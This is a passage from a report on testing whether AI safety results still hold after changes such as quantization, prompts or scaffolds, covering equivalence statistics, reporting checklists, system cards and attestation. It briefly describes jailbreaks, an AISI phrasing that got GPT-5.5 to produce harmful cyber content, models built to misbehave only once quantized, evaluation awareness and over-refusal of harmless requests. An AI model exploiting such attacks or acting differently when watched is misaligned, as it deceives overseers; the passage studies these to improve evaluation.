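A model that refuses everything would pass a one-sided test on harmful requests. In a second experiment, Kaya used 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's training. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with these prompts less often than the original, by 10.3 percentage points, but it also refused harmless requests written in the same style more often, by 5.7 points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. A developer that cares about such refusals can run a second one-sided test on harmless requests, with its own margin.

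In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) at Amazon developed a test that looks for damage to a model. They count only the items whose result changed. If the model is no worse, about half of these should have gone from right to wrong, and a much larger share is evidence of damage. The test detected a drop of 0.79 points over about 25,000 items. But a developer that finds no damage may have run too few items to detect it. To keep a safety result, the developer needs a non-inferiority test, which assumes damage until the data rule it out.

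Such a test can also be inconclusive. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) examined how much accuracy a model loses when researchers alter its internal activity to change its tone, and whether quantization increases that loss. The 8-bit versions differed from the originals by −1.0 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +0.7, and counted as equivalent. The 4-bit versions differed by −1.7 points, but the interval ran from −6.7 to +3.3, so the verdict was "inconclusive", one of three registered in advance. A developer with that verdict has no evidence of harm, but also no grounds for applying the old result to the new configuration.

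### Published claims that nothing changed

Companies that release compressed models rarely run such tests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used public results for individual test questions to compare compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases, each covering one pair of models on one task. The median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median churn was 12.0%. In 145 cases, the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a 198-question geography test, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

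The oldest of these models date from 2023, and compression methods have improved since then. Among newer models from one vendor, median churn was 4.8% and the median net change was 0.9 points. Even so, only 17% of the newer cases could pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, and only 6% showed a detectable difference. Most of the rest had too few questions to show either equivalence or a difference.

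Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. One was ineligible because the quoted sentence did not appear in the source. None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a figure measured afterwards. None came with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check it.

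The audit does not show that these claims are wrong. Eleven of the 16 gave enough information for Singh to judge the size of the test, and ten of those tests had enough questions for a 2-point margin. The claims are about accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about safety reporting, and 16 are too few to represent the field. But they suggest that developers could often meet a stated standard with tests they already run. By comparison, the scaffold study described earlier set a 2-point margin in advance.

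### How many items does a test need?

Singh's clearest example compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with the popular compression methods GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Both methods adjust the compressed weights using a small sample of text, so Singh repeated the comparison with five different samples. On average, the GPTQ version scored 74.28% and the AWQ version 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. But only the GPTQ version was right on 9.12% of the problems, and only the AWQ version on 8.54%, for a churn of 17.66%. The GPTQ version scored higher with four of the text samples and the AWQ version with the other.

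A single run of 1,000 problems could not have shown that the two versions were equivalent within 2 points. At this level of churn, the 90% interval extends 2.2 points on each side of the estimate, so the test would fail even if both versions scored the same.

The number of items a test needs follows from two requirements. To pass a one-sided test, the measured change has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin, which limits the chance of wrongly passing a version at the margin to 5%. The developer also wants a good chance of passing, say 80%, if the versions are in fact equally good. In that case the measured change will be less than 0.84 standard errors above zero 80% of the time. The margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors wide. Since the standard error is √(churn/*n*), this gives

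*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² · churn / *m*².

With churn of 0.1766 and a margin of 0.02, *n* is 2,730, which is Singh's figure.

However, Singh presents this as the requirement for a two-sided equivalence test, and it is too low for that. In such a test, the measured change must stay between the lower and upper limits, so the 20% chance of failure is split between them. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, therefore uses the value for 10%, which is 1.28, when the true difference is zero. The example then needs about 3,780 problems, because with 2,730, two equally good versions would pass only about 60% of the time. The correction raises all of Singh's requirements by 39%, but the ten tests that were large enough still are, because they could detect differences of half the margin or less.

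For a one-sided safety test, 0.84 is the right value. The table gives the number of items for several levels of churn.

| Churn | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 6,180 | 24,700 |
| 18% | 2,780 | 11,100 | 44,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. That number also grows with churn, so a change that alters many outcomes needs more items than one that alters few, even if both are harmless. Churn of 2% is about as low as a developer can expect on some tests. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% of results changed when they reran the same model in the same way, and 2.4% to 2.8% changed when they changed only the hardware or the serving software.

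If Heron Chat gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, a margin of half a percentage point would allow that rate to rise to 1.5%, a 50% increase. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would then have a 78% chance of at least one success, up from 63%. The drug regulators' upper limit of 125% would allow a rate of only 1.25%. With the same 2% churn, the developer would need about 19,800 requests to show that the rate is within that limit.

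Widely used safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, which at 2% churn is enough for a margin of about 1.5 points. Evaluators can save effort by dropping items that almost never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on about 12,000 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the set almost in half while keeping most of the questions that compression affected. Dropping items is riskier for safety, because a request that the old version always refused may be the one that matters most if the new version answers it.

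Running the same items more often is not a substitute for adding more items. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared two designs of an AI agent in 90 paired runs, but these covered only 15 tasks, so the results were not all independent. Four of the six versions tested failed to show non-inferiority only because their intervals were too wide. Long agent tasks are also expensive. AISI paid about $10 for a long attempt. At that rate, running 4,950 tasks once under each of two configurations would cost about $99,000, and someone would first have to write the tasks.

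The developer should also compare each new version with the one it originally tested, as drug manufacturers compare a changed drug with the approved recipe. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each made Heron Chat 0.4 points worse could all stay within a half-point margin, yet leave it 4 points worse overall.

### Failures that never appeared

A developer may want to show that the most serious failures almost never happen. The earlier calculation for 20 failed intrusion attempts has a shortcut for larger tests, called the rule of three. A developer that sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is about 5%.

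*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested the effect of compressing the key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that a model uses as it writes. Mistral-Small-24B had refused about 510 of AdvBench's requests, and after 4-bit compression it still refused all of them. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of such refusals could still fail under compression. The paper's slightly more cautious method gives 0.7%. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, a developer would need 30,000 trials without a failure, varied enough to count as independent.

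### No blood level for models

The analogy with drugs is weakest on what to measure. The concentration of a drug in the blood is a proxy for its effects, so a test on a few dozen volunteers can establish whether a new tablet will work for every condition the drug treats. Nobody has found a comparable measure for a model's safety.

Kaya tested three measures that might show whether compression had changed a model's safety behaviour, and none was reliable. The first was how well the compressed model predicted the original's harmless replies. The format that scored worst on this measure, of those Kaya compared, left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour unchanged in the forced-start test, while Llama-3.2-3B, which lost the least of the three models at 4 bits, had the largest shift on jailbreak prompts. The second was the number of bits per weight, but two formats with 5 bits per weight had different effects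 on Qwen2.5-3B. The third was movement along a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers have linked to refusal. Compression moved both affected models along this direction as expected, but it also moved versions whose behaviour stayed the same.

To find out why, Kaya built versions with random errors as large as the rounding errors. On average, these barely changed behaviour. When Kaya scaled the real rounding error up or down, the shift in behaviour grew or shrank with it, and reversing the error appeared to reverse the shift. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs from one compressed version to the next. Kaya concludes that developers must test each compressed version against its original.

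Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between safety and perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Compressing Mistral-7B's cache to 4 bits raised perplexity by only 3%, but the model answered 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had refused before. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold, but only 1.7% of its refusals failed. Xu and colleagues' diagnostic needs only 20 prompts and correctly predicted which repair would work for ten models. But it counts failed refusals under two kinds of compression, so it is closer to a small safety test than to an indirect measure like perplexity.

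The best reply is that models need a stand-in less than drugs do, since a developer can collect thousands of a model's answers in an afternoon. Medical researchers also compare outcomes directly when they have to. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* distinguishes such trials, which compare how well treatments work, from bioequivalence trials. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a direct comparison in children with pneumonia, which tested whether a lower antibiotic dose was as good as a higher one. The margin was 8 percentage points, and the measured difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9. A safety test with a percentage-point margin has the same structure.

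This reply works well for refusals, which are quick to test, but less well for sabotage during long projects, where each trial is slow and failures may be rare. A direct test also covers only the behaviour it measures. Kaya's two experiments both measured whether a model complied with harmful requests, but Qwen2.5-3B shifted only when Kaya started its reply, and Llama-3.2-3B only when it started the reply itself. A developer that ran only one experiment would have missed the change in one of the models. The developer would need a separate test for each kind of behaviour it makes claims about, whereas a drug company can rely on the same two blood measures throughout.

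### Severe failures behind a stable average

In Xu and colleagues' tests, Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of AdvBench's requests both before and after 4-bit cache compression. Comparing only the average refusal rates would have shown no change. But after compression, the model answered 10.6% of the requests it had previously refused, or about 40, and refused about as many that it had previously answered.

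Pooling results from several models can hide even larger changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression raised the overall refusal rate for safe prompts only from 18.6% to 19.1%, although the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for one model and fell by 15.2 for another.

High churn doesn't always mean harm. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the outcome for 3% to 10% of requests without a significant shift in the overall rate. Kübler and colleagues compared two 8-bit set-ups of the same model. One changed 8.7% of results with no measurable loss of accuracy, while the other changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. Many changed outcomes are borderline cases that could have gone either way under the old configuration, and a developer that treated every change as harm would reject almost every update.

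The best way to address the problem of averages is to test severe requests separately and count only changes for the worse. Statisticians distinguish between equivalence on average and individual equivalence, which requires most individual differences to stay within set limits. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* gives methods for planning such tests. For Heron Chat, the developer could select 200 requests for help with mass-casualty weapons and send each one 50 times to both versions. If the old version refused a request every time and the new one answers it five times, that is clear evidence of a problem. If both versions answer a request about once in 50 attempts, the problem existed before the new prompt, and counting only changes for the worse avoids attributing it to that prompt.

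Dividing the items this way makes each test smaller, so the developer gets wider intervals where it most wants narrow ones. Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues control for this by checking whether the largest drop on any one benchmark is bigger than chance would produce across all of them. Only more items would narrow the intervals, and there may not be 5,000 distinct ways to ask for help with the same weapon.

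### Attackers choose the items

An equivalence test estimates how often a model fails on a particular set of requests. Unlike patients, who don't look for the tablet most likely to harm them, attackers look for the request most likely to succeed. Two versions of Heron Chat could have the same failure rate on 5,000 requests even though the new prompt has introduced a weakness that none of those requests exploits.

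Changes may also be more common on the inputs attackers look for. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied compressed reward models, which score other models' answers. Compression changed a low single-digit percentage of their decisions on ordinary chat, but 12% to 13% on deliberately difficult comparisons. Someone can also build in a weakness on purpose. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models that behave well at full precision, and so would pass a test of the original, but misbehave once a user quantizes them.

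Evaluators can respond by making the attack part of the test. The developer would choose a list of harmful goals instead of a fixed list of requests, give the same team of attackers the same time and budget against each version, and record which goals they achieve. Each goal is one item in a paired test. If 10% of the goals have different outcomes on the two versions and the margin is 5 points, about 250 goals are enough. The attackers must develop new attacks for the new version, because replaying attacks that worked on the old one would make the new one look safer than it is. They should also attack the versions in random order, because what they learn from the first will help them with the second.

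A version that passes is about as hard to attack as the old one for people with the testers' skill and budget, but a more skilled attacker may find a weakness in only one of them. Drug trials have a similar limit, since healthy volunteers don't represent every patient, but a regulator can recruit the kind of patients it is worried about. A developer can't recruit the attackers it worries about most, and it may not know what they can do until they have succeeded.

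## Do reporting checklists work, and what do AI developers report now?

To show that a new configuration is as safe as the tested one, a developer needs a record of the tested configuration, and so does anyone who checks its work. Medical journals once had a similar problem, because readers of a clinical trial often couldn't tell how patients had been assigned to treatments or exactly what those treatments were. In 1996 a group of researchers and editors published a checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which many journals now ask authors to follow. CONSORT's effect on trial reports gives some idea of what a checklist could do for AI safety results.

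### CONSORT and its extension for AI

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues published the current version, which has 30 items, in 2025. Authors have to describe the treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it, including who gave it, how and when. A separate item covers what happened in practice, such as whether patients kept to the treatment and whether staff delivered it as planned. Authors also have to report and explain important changes after the trial began, including any outcomes they had not specified in advance.

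AI evaluators could likewise report both the settings they planned to use and the settings recorded in the run logs. This requirement would have given CyberMetric's developers a good chance of noticing that the sampling settings in their paper didn't match those in their program.

CONSORT-AI, an extension by Liu and colleagues (2020), adds 14 items for trials of AI in medicine. Under these items, authors report which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained and selected its inputs, and how they dealt with poor or missing inputs. They also report whether people helped to handle the inputs and what skills those people needed. Suppose a program looks for eye disease in photographs, and a trained nurse retakes every blurred picture before the program analyzes it. The trial's result applies to clinics with such a nurse, but may not apply to a pharmacy where customers photograph their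 own eyes. CONSORT-AI was designed for software that takes an input and returns a finding, so it has no items for token budgets or scaffolds.

### Did CONSORT improve reporting?

In a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Turner and colleagues (2012) combined 50 earlier evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than journals that did not on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

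The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients so that they can't steer particular patients towards a treatment. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe this adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of trials in other journals did so, about 54% of those in endorsing journals would, and almost half still wouldn't.

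These differences can't be attributed entirely to the checklist, because journals that endorse it may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. But endorsement can mean as little as a line in the instructions to authors, so the comparison may underestimate the effect of enforcing the checklist. Reporting has improved over time. Dechartres and colleagues (2017) examined 20,920 trials and found that the share with an unclear method of random assignment fell from 69% in 1986–1990 to 31% in 2011–2014, by publication date.

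Descriptions of the treatment itself remained poor. Hoffmann and colleagues (2013) found that trials in leading medical journals adequately described only 39% of 137 non-drug treatments, such as exercise programmes. The figure rose to 59% after the researchers wrote to the trials' authors, so many papers had omitted details that their authors could supply. A non-drug treatment is the closest medical parallel to an inference configuration, because it has many parts and no standard label that identifies them all.

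Trials of medical AI show the same weakness. Martindale and colleagues (2024) checked 65 of them against the CONSORT-AI checklist. The median trial reported 90% of the items, but authors often omitted some, including the algorithm's version. A paper can therefore meet most of the checklist without stating which version of the software the trial tested.

The COMPare project revealed a more serious limitation. Over six weeks, Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorse CONSORT, against the outcomes the researchers had registered or written into their protocols. On average, the published papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared new outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

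AI developers can also choose which configuration to report after seeing the results, since the ranking of models on a benchmark such as XSTest can depend on the configuration. Goldacre and colleagues could detect switched outcomes because trial researchers register their plans publicly. AI developers rarely do this for safety tests, so nobody could audit them in the same way. They also publish their own model cards, so no editor can refuse an incomplete one.

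### STREAM

The nearest AI counterpart to CONSORT is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and cite CONSORT as a precedent. Its 28 items fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to;
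- how evaluators built and graded the test;
- elicitation;
- the model's performance;
- the performance of people or another baseline on the same test;
- the developer's conclusions.

A report earns half a point for meeting an item's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting all of its requirements. Only information in the report counts, so a developer can't rely on a benchmark's original paper to supply missing details. The three elicitation items cover most of the inference configuration.

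| Elicitation item | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had the full set of safeguards | If none was the released version, an estimate of how its capabilities differ |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether the evaluators tried to get around them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they did not try; how far refusals affected the result |
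| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling strategy, tools, scaffold and any extra training | A detailed account, with limits on tokens or time, settings such as temperature, how the evaluators designed the prompts and, if possible, examples |

The developer of Heron Code, the invented coding agent from earlier sections, could meet the minimum for elicitation methods by writing that the model ran in a loop with a command line. Full credit would also require stating that each attempt stopped at 5 million tokens. A report can therefore earn half a point while omitting one of the settings with the largest known effects. Such a report could also omit the five-token limit that ruined GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark.

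McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators name an open-source scaffold instead of describing it. This works if readers can look up the exact code, so the report should also give the version. A general label such as "map-reduce" isn't enough, because Gringras's two map-reduce scaffolds had very different effects.

Under another item, in the performance group, a report should include results from other test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this item with an invented model, Apex 2.7.

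| Configuration of Apex 2.7 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard methods and limits | 47.3% |
| Additional scaffolding, standard limits | 52.6% |
| Additional scaffolding, extended limits, best of five answers | 63.7% |

In another of their invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. If that threshold applied to Apex, the model would fall below it in the standard configuration but not in the most generous one. A developer that reported only the first row would have described its settings accurately but still left readers with the wrong conclusion. Yet the reporting standard doesn't require such a table, and a developer that ran no alternative conditions earns full credit by explaining why.

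STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can satisfy it even if the tests were badly flawed. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They expect that others could extend the standard to cybersecurity fairly easily. Extending it to alignment evaluations would probably take more work, because a large budget and good tools bring out a model's abilities, but there is no agreed set-up for bringing out its worst tendencies.

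### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, then settled disagreements with the third. The researchers sent the results to the companies for comment.

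Sixteen of the 23 items assessed appeared at least in part in one or more of the reports, and eight appeared in full. But no single report came close to including them all. OpenAI's report met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of laboratory protocols, and on 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions. Anthropic's report met the minimum on 11 of 23 items for its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind's did so on 5 of 19 for its own.

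None of the three reports met the item on elicitation methods, so readers lacked a proper account of the prompts, sampling, tools and limits behind the scores. The reports also omitted sample questions and any statement of what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions.

One case study shows why a missing explanation matters. OpenAI tested o3 on virology problems in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio, which created the problems, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have been close to the highest score the easier format could measure, which would have hidden o3's progress. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI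 could have warned that the easier format might not distinguish between strong models.

These results can't show whether STREAM works, because all three reports predate it. All three assessors also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that applying it required some judgement. But the results provide a baseline, and someone could now score later reports in the same way, as medical researchers did with trials before and after CONSORT.

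### Settings missing across the field

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey that covers ordinary benchmarks as well as safety tests. It introduces a public tool that gathers results from leaderboards, papers and developers, and flags missing information. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 by another count in the paper).

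At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The tool looks for settings such as temperature, top-p, the token limit, the prompt template and whether the model used reasoning. The percentage counts a result that lacks one setting the same as a result that lacks them all. For example, if there were five such settings and each was present half the time, independently of the others, about 97% of results would lack at least one.

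It is more informative to compare developers with outsiders who reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings, and the developers' contained none. Part of the gap may come from the tool's reliance on a shared database, which takes contributions from volunteers and converts the logs of common evaluation programs. A temperature mentioned deep in a long PDF may never reach it. Even so, a reader who uses the database to compare models would not find the setting.

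For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings, scoring programs or model versions could explain many of these disagreements, but nobody can tell which without knowing the settings.

Ghosh and colleagues doubt that developers will fill in another form, since earlier documentation schemes that relied on forms had little uptake. Their tool extracts information automatically where it can, and it can still use a partly complete record. McCaslin and colleagues are more hopeful about checklists and point to the machine-learning conferences that have adopted them. The two approaches can be combined. Evaluation software needs the temperature and token limit to run a test, so it can record them automatically, but it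 can't record why the evaluators chose those settings or whether a better scaffold might have changed the result.

### What developers advise

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators choose a set-up that suits the claim they are testing. To estimate what a model can do, they should give it the best tools, scaffold and budget that a capable user would reasonably have, and explain why this is a fair stand-in. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget in advance, and use a shared scaffold or a fixed set of them. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary they are worried about.

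The advice on safeguards draws on AISI's test of GPT-5.5. AISI's experts found a phrasing that made the model produce harmful cyber content for every request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a scaffold that inserted this phrasing automatically and kept it in place over many turns. Evaluators who typed simple requests by hand could have concluded only that the safeguards resist simple requests. OpenAI adds that an unrealistically large budget can instead make an attack look more likely or more serious than it is.

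OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline test through Codex, so that one result comes from an interface customers use. The equivalent for Heron would be a test in Heron Code as sold, alongside the tests with a larger budget and fewer safeguards.

The reporting schemes overlap less than might be expected.

| Part of the configuration | STREAM's elicitation items | OpenAI's list | Main settings checked by Evaluation Cards |
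|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Sampling settings, for full credit | Not named | Temperature, top-p, token limit |
| Prompts | How evaluators prompted the model; examples if possible | Part of the harness | Prompt template |
| Scaffold and tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Budget | Limits on tokens or time, for full credit | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Token limit, reasoning |
| Safeguards | Those active, and attempts to get around them | Those in the tested system | No |
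| Serving software and precision | Not named | Not named | No |

A developer could fill the gap in the last row by stating the precision in one line. Precision usually has little effect on scores, but it can occasionally change a small model's score a lot.

STREAM and the playbook focus mainly on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, instead gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm. Its examples include a user who asks for instructions for self-harm and one who innocently asks about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

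The basic question in such a test, according to Anthropic, is whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. For the test to work in a real product, the input has to include everything that reaches the model. When a user of Heron Chat asks about a dose, the model also receives a system prompt, and it may receive search results or an earlier message in which the user mentioned being pregnant. A report that gave only the user's question would not fully identify the input.

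### Recent system cards

Anthropic's system cards from September 2026 show how much one developer now reports about the configurations it tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic commits to stating in each section which of the two it tested. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also states the conditions of several tests.

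| Test | Configuration named | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Mythos 5.1 | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon; could not replace rare experts |
| Single harmful requests | Mythos 5.1 | Somewhat more undesirable answers than recent Claude models |
| The same kind of requests on claude.ai | Mythos 5.1 with the app's system prompt | Better handling than without the prompt |
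| Running a covert influence campaign | A "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, without safeguards | Within the range for a risk threshold; Anthropic calls the result inconclusive |
| Malicious coding and computer use | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production | Refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared |

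Anthropic has good reasons for testing different configurations. A capability test with filters on might measure the filters instead of the model, while a test of what ordinary users experience should include the safeguards they get. Readers can see that Opus 5.5's low refusal rate describes the model without some of the protections customers will have. This figure is conservative if the production safeguards only remove harmful answers.

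Names can still cause confusion. Anthropic's introduction to the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card says that Mythos 5.1 relaxes *certain* safeguards for vetted users. A page later, Anthropic describes the Mythos 5.1 it tested as having *no* safeguards. Yet this model refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it evidently kept its refusal training. Anthropic also uses "no safeguards" for the helpful-only version. A careful reader can infer at least three configurations: the helpful-only version, the Mythos 5.1 tested without added filters, and the Mythos 5.1 that a vetted laboratory can use. Listing the active safeguards for each test, as STREAM requires, would spare readers from having to infer this.

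The card's executive summary also leaves out decoding settings and token budgets, although these may matter as much as safeguards to a reader judging what an agent can do. Anthropic puts such details in later sections of its cards, and they can be wrong. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the budget for one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Until then, a customer who planned to run the model with a million tokens could have thought the test matched their set-up. Anthropic published the correction at the front of the card, but readers can't count on seeing a correction when the setting itself is unpublished.

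Anthropic uses the system prompt to fix safety problems. Before releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it had room for improvement in parts of child safety. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed these problems, and Anthropic said it was working on better training for future models. But a company that built a counselling app through the API would have to write its own system prompt, so the improved results on claude.ai would not apply to its users. When a result depends on the system prompt, a card should identify the version of the prompt as well as the model.

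OpenAI has also reported some of the test conditions behind its GPT-6 Astra findings, such as the instructions in its tests of monitor evasion. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called that earlier model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. But length is a poor measure of good reporting, because a reader who wants the token budget for one test might prefer a page of settings to two hundred pages of discussion.

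Even a complete list of settings wouldn't show whether the model suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong contributor cheema examined Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had looked inside the model for signs that it was treating an alignment test as a test and that this affected its behavior. Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

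Anthropic could give a rough answer by reporting the misbehaviour rate for each group of transcripts. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of all transcripts. If it never misbehaved in the 43%, its rate in the remaining 57% would be 1%/0.57, or about 1.75%. If the two rates were equal, awareness would be less of a worry. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because scenarios that look like tests may differ in other ways, and the method may miss some cases of awareness.

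OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators report how they checked whether a model suspected it was being tested. In its example, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these cases, and in none of the comparison cases without the warning. Reporting only the scores and settings would have made the result look more reassuring than it was.

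### Secrecy and attestation

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. A full account of how evaluators got the best answers on a bioweapons test would include prompts that an attacker could copy, and a precise description of a filter could help people get around it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also cites commercial sensitivity, giving information about computing power and training as examples.

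These reasons apply to some settings much more than to others. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that Heron's developer allowed 5 million tokens, used a temperature of 0.2 and made 20 attempts. Attackers can choose their own budgets, and customers can often set the temperature. An attacker could learn more from the prompts that defeated Heron's refusals. A developer could therefore publish most of the configuration and withhold a few items, even under OpenAI's broad exception for security and confidentiality.

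For details too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation, in which the developer shares the details with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the public report. A developer that does this loses no credit under STREAM. Developers can also publish sample questions with the pathogen names and laboratory steps redacted, leaving enough to show how hard the questions are.

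Anthropic redacted some passages in the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the whole document and may be able to hold the company to it, but their access does not give the public an independent statement about the redacted passages.

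The value of an outside statement depends on what the reviewers saw and whether the developer could suppress their conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses both. The reviewers, who work for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for what they call a relatively lightweight review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after comments from the company but changed none of their conclusions.

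A favourable review is weaker evidence if the developer could have vetoed it. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three critical ones, the public would see only the seven favourable ones. Readers can only allow for this if they know how many reviews the developer commissioned. Anthropic has since changed its terms. Under the arrangement it announced in October 2026, a METR team has access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's reports.

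Attestation also gives readers only part of the information they need. An institute can confirm that Heron's developer tested the model thoroughly, but if the tested configuration is secret, customers can't compare it with their own to see whether the result covers their agent. The institute would need to describe the tested range as well as vouch for the work. It could say, without revealing any prompts, that the tests covered agents with a command line, up to 50 million tokens and no filters. A customer running Heron Code with 5 million tokens and an added web browser would then know that the tests covered the token budget but not the browser.

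## What do laws, codes and official guidance require?

STREAM and OpenAI's list are voluntary, so a developer can leave out a token budget without breaking any rule. The European Union comes closest to tying safety results to configurations by law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice details how they can do so. US state laws require much less. Government institutes have published more detailed advice on test settings, but developers don't have to follow it.

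### Whom the EU code binds

The EU's strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

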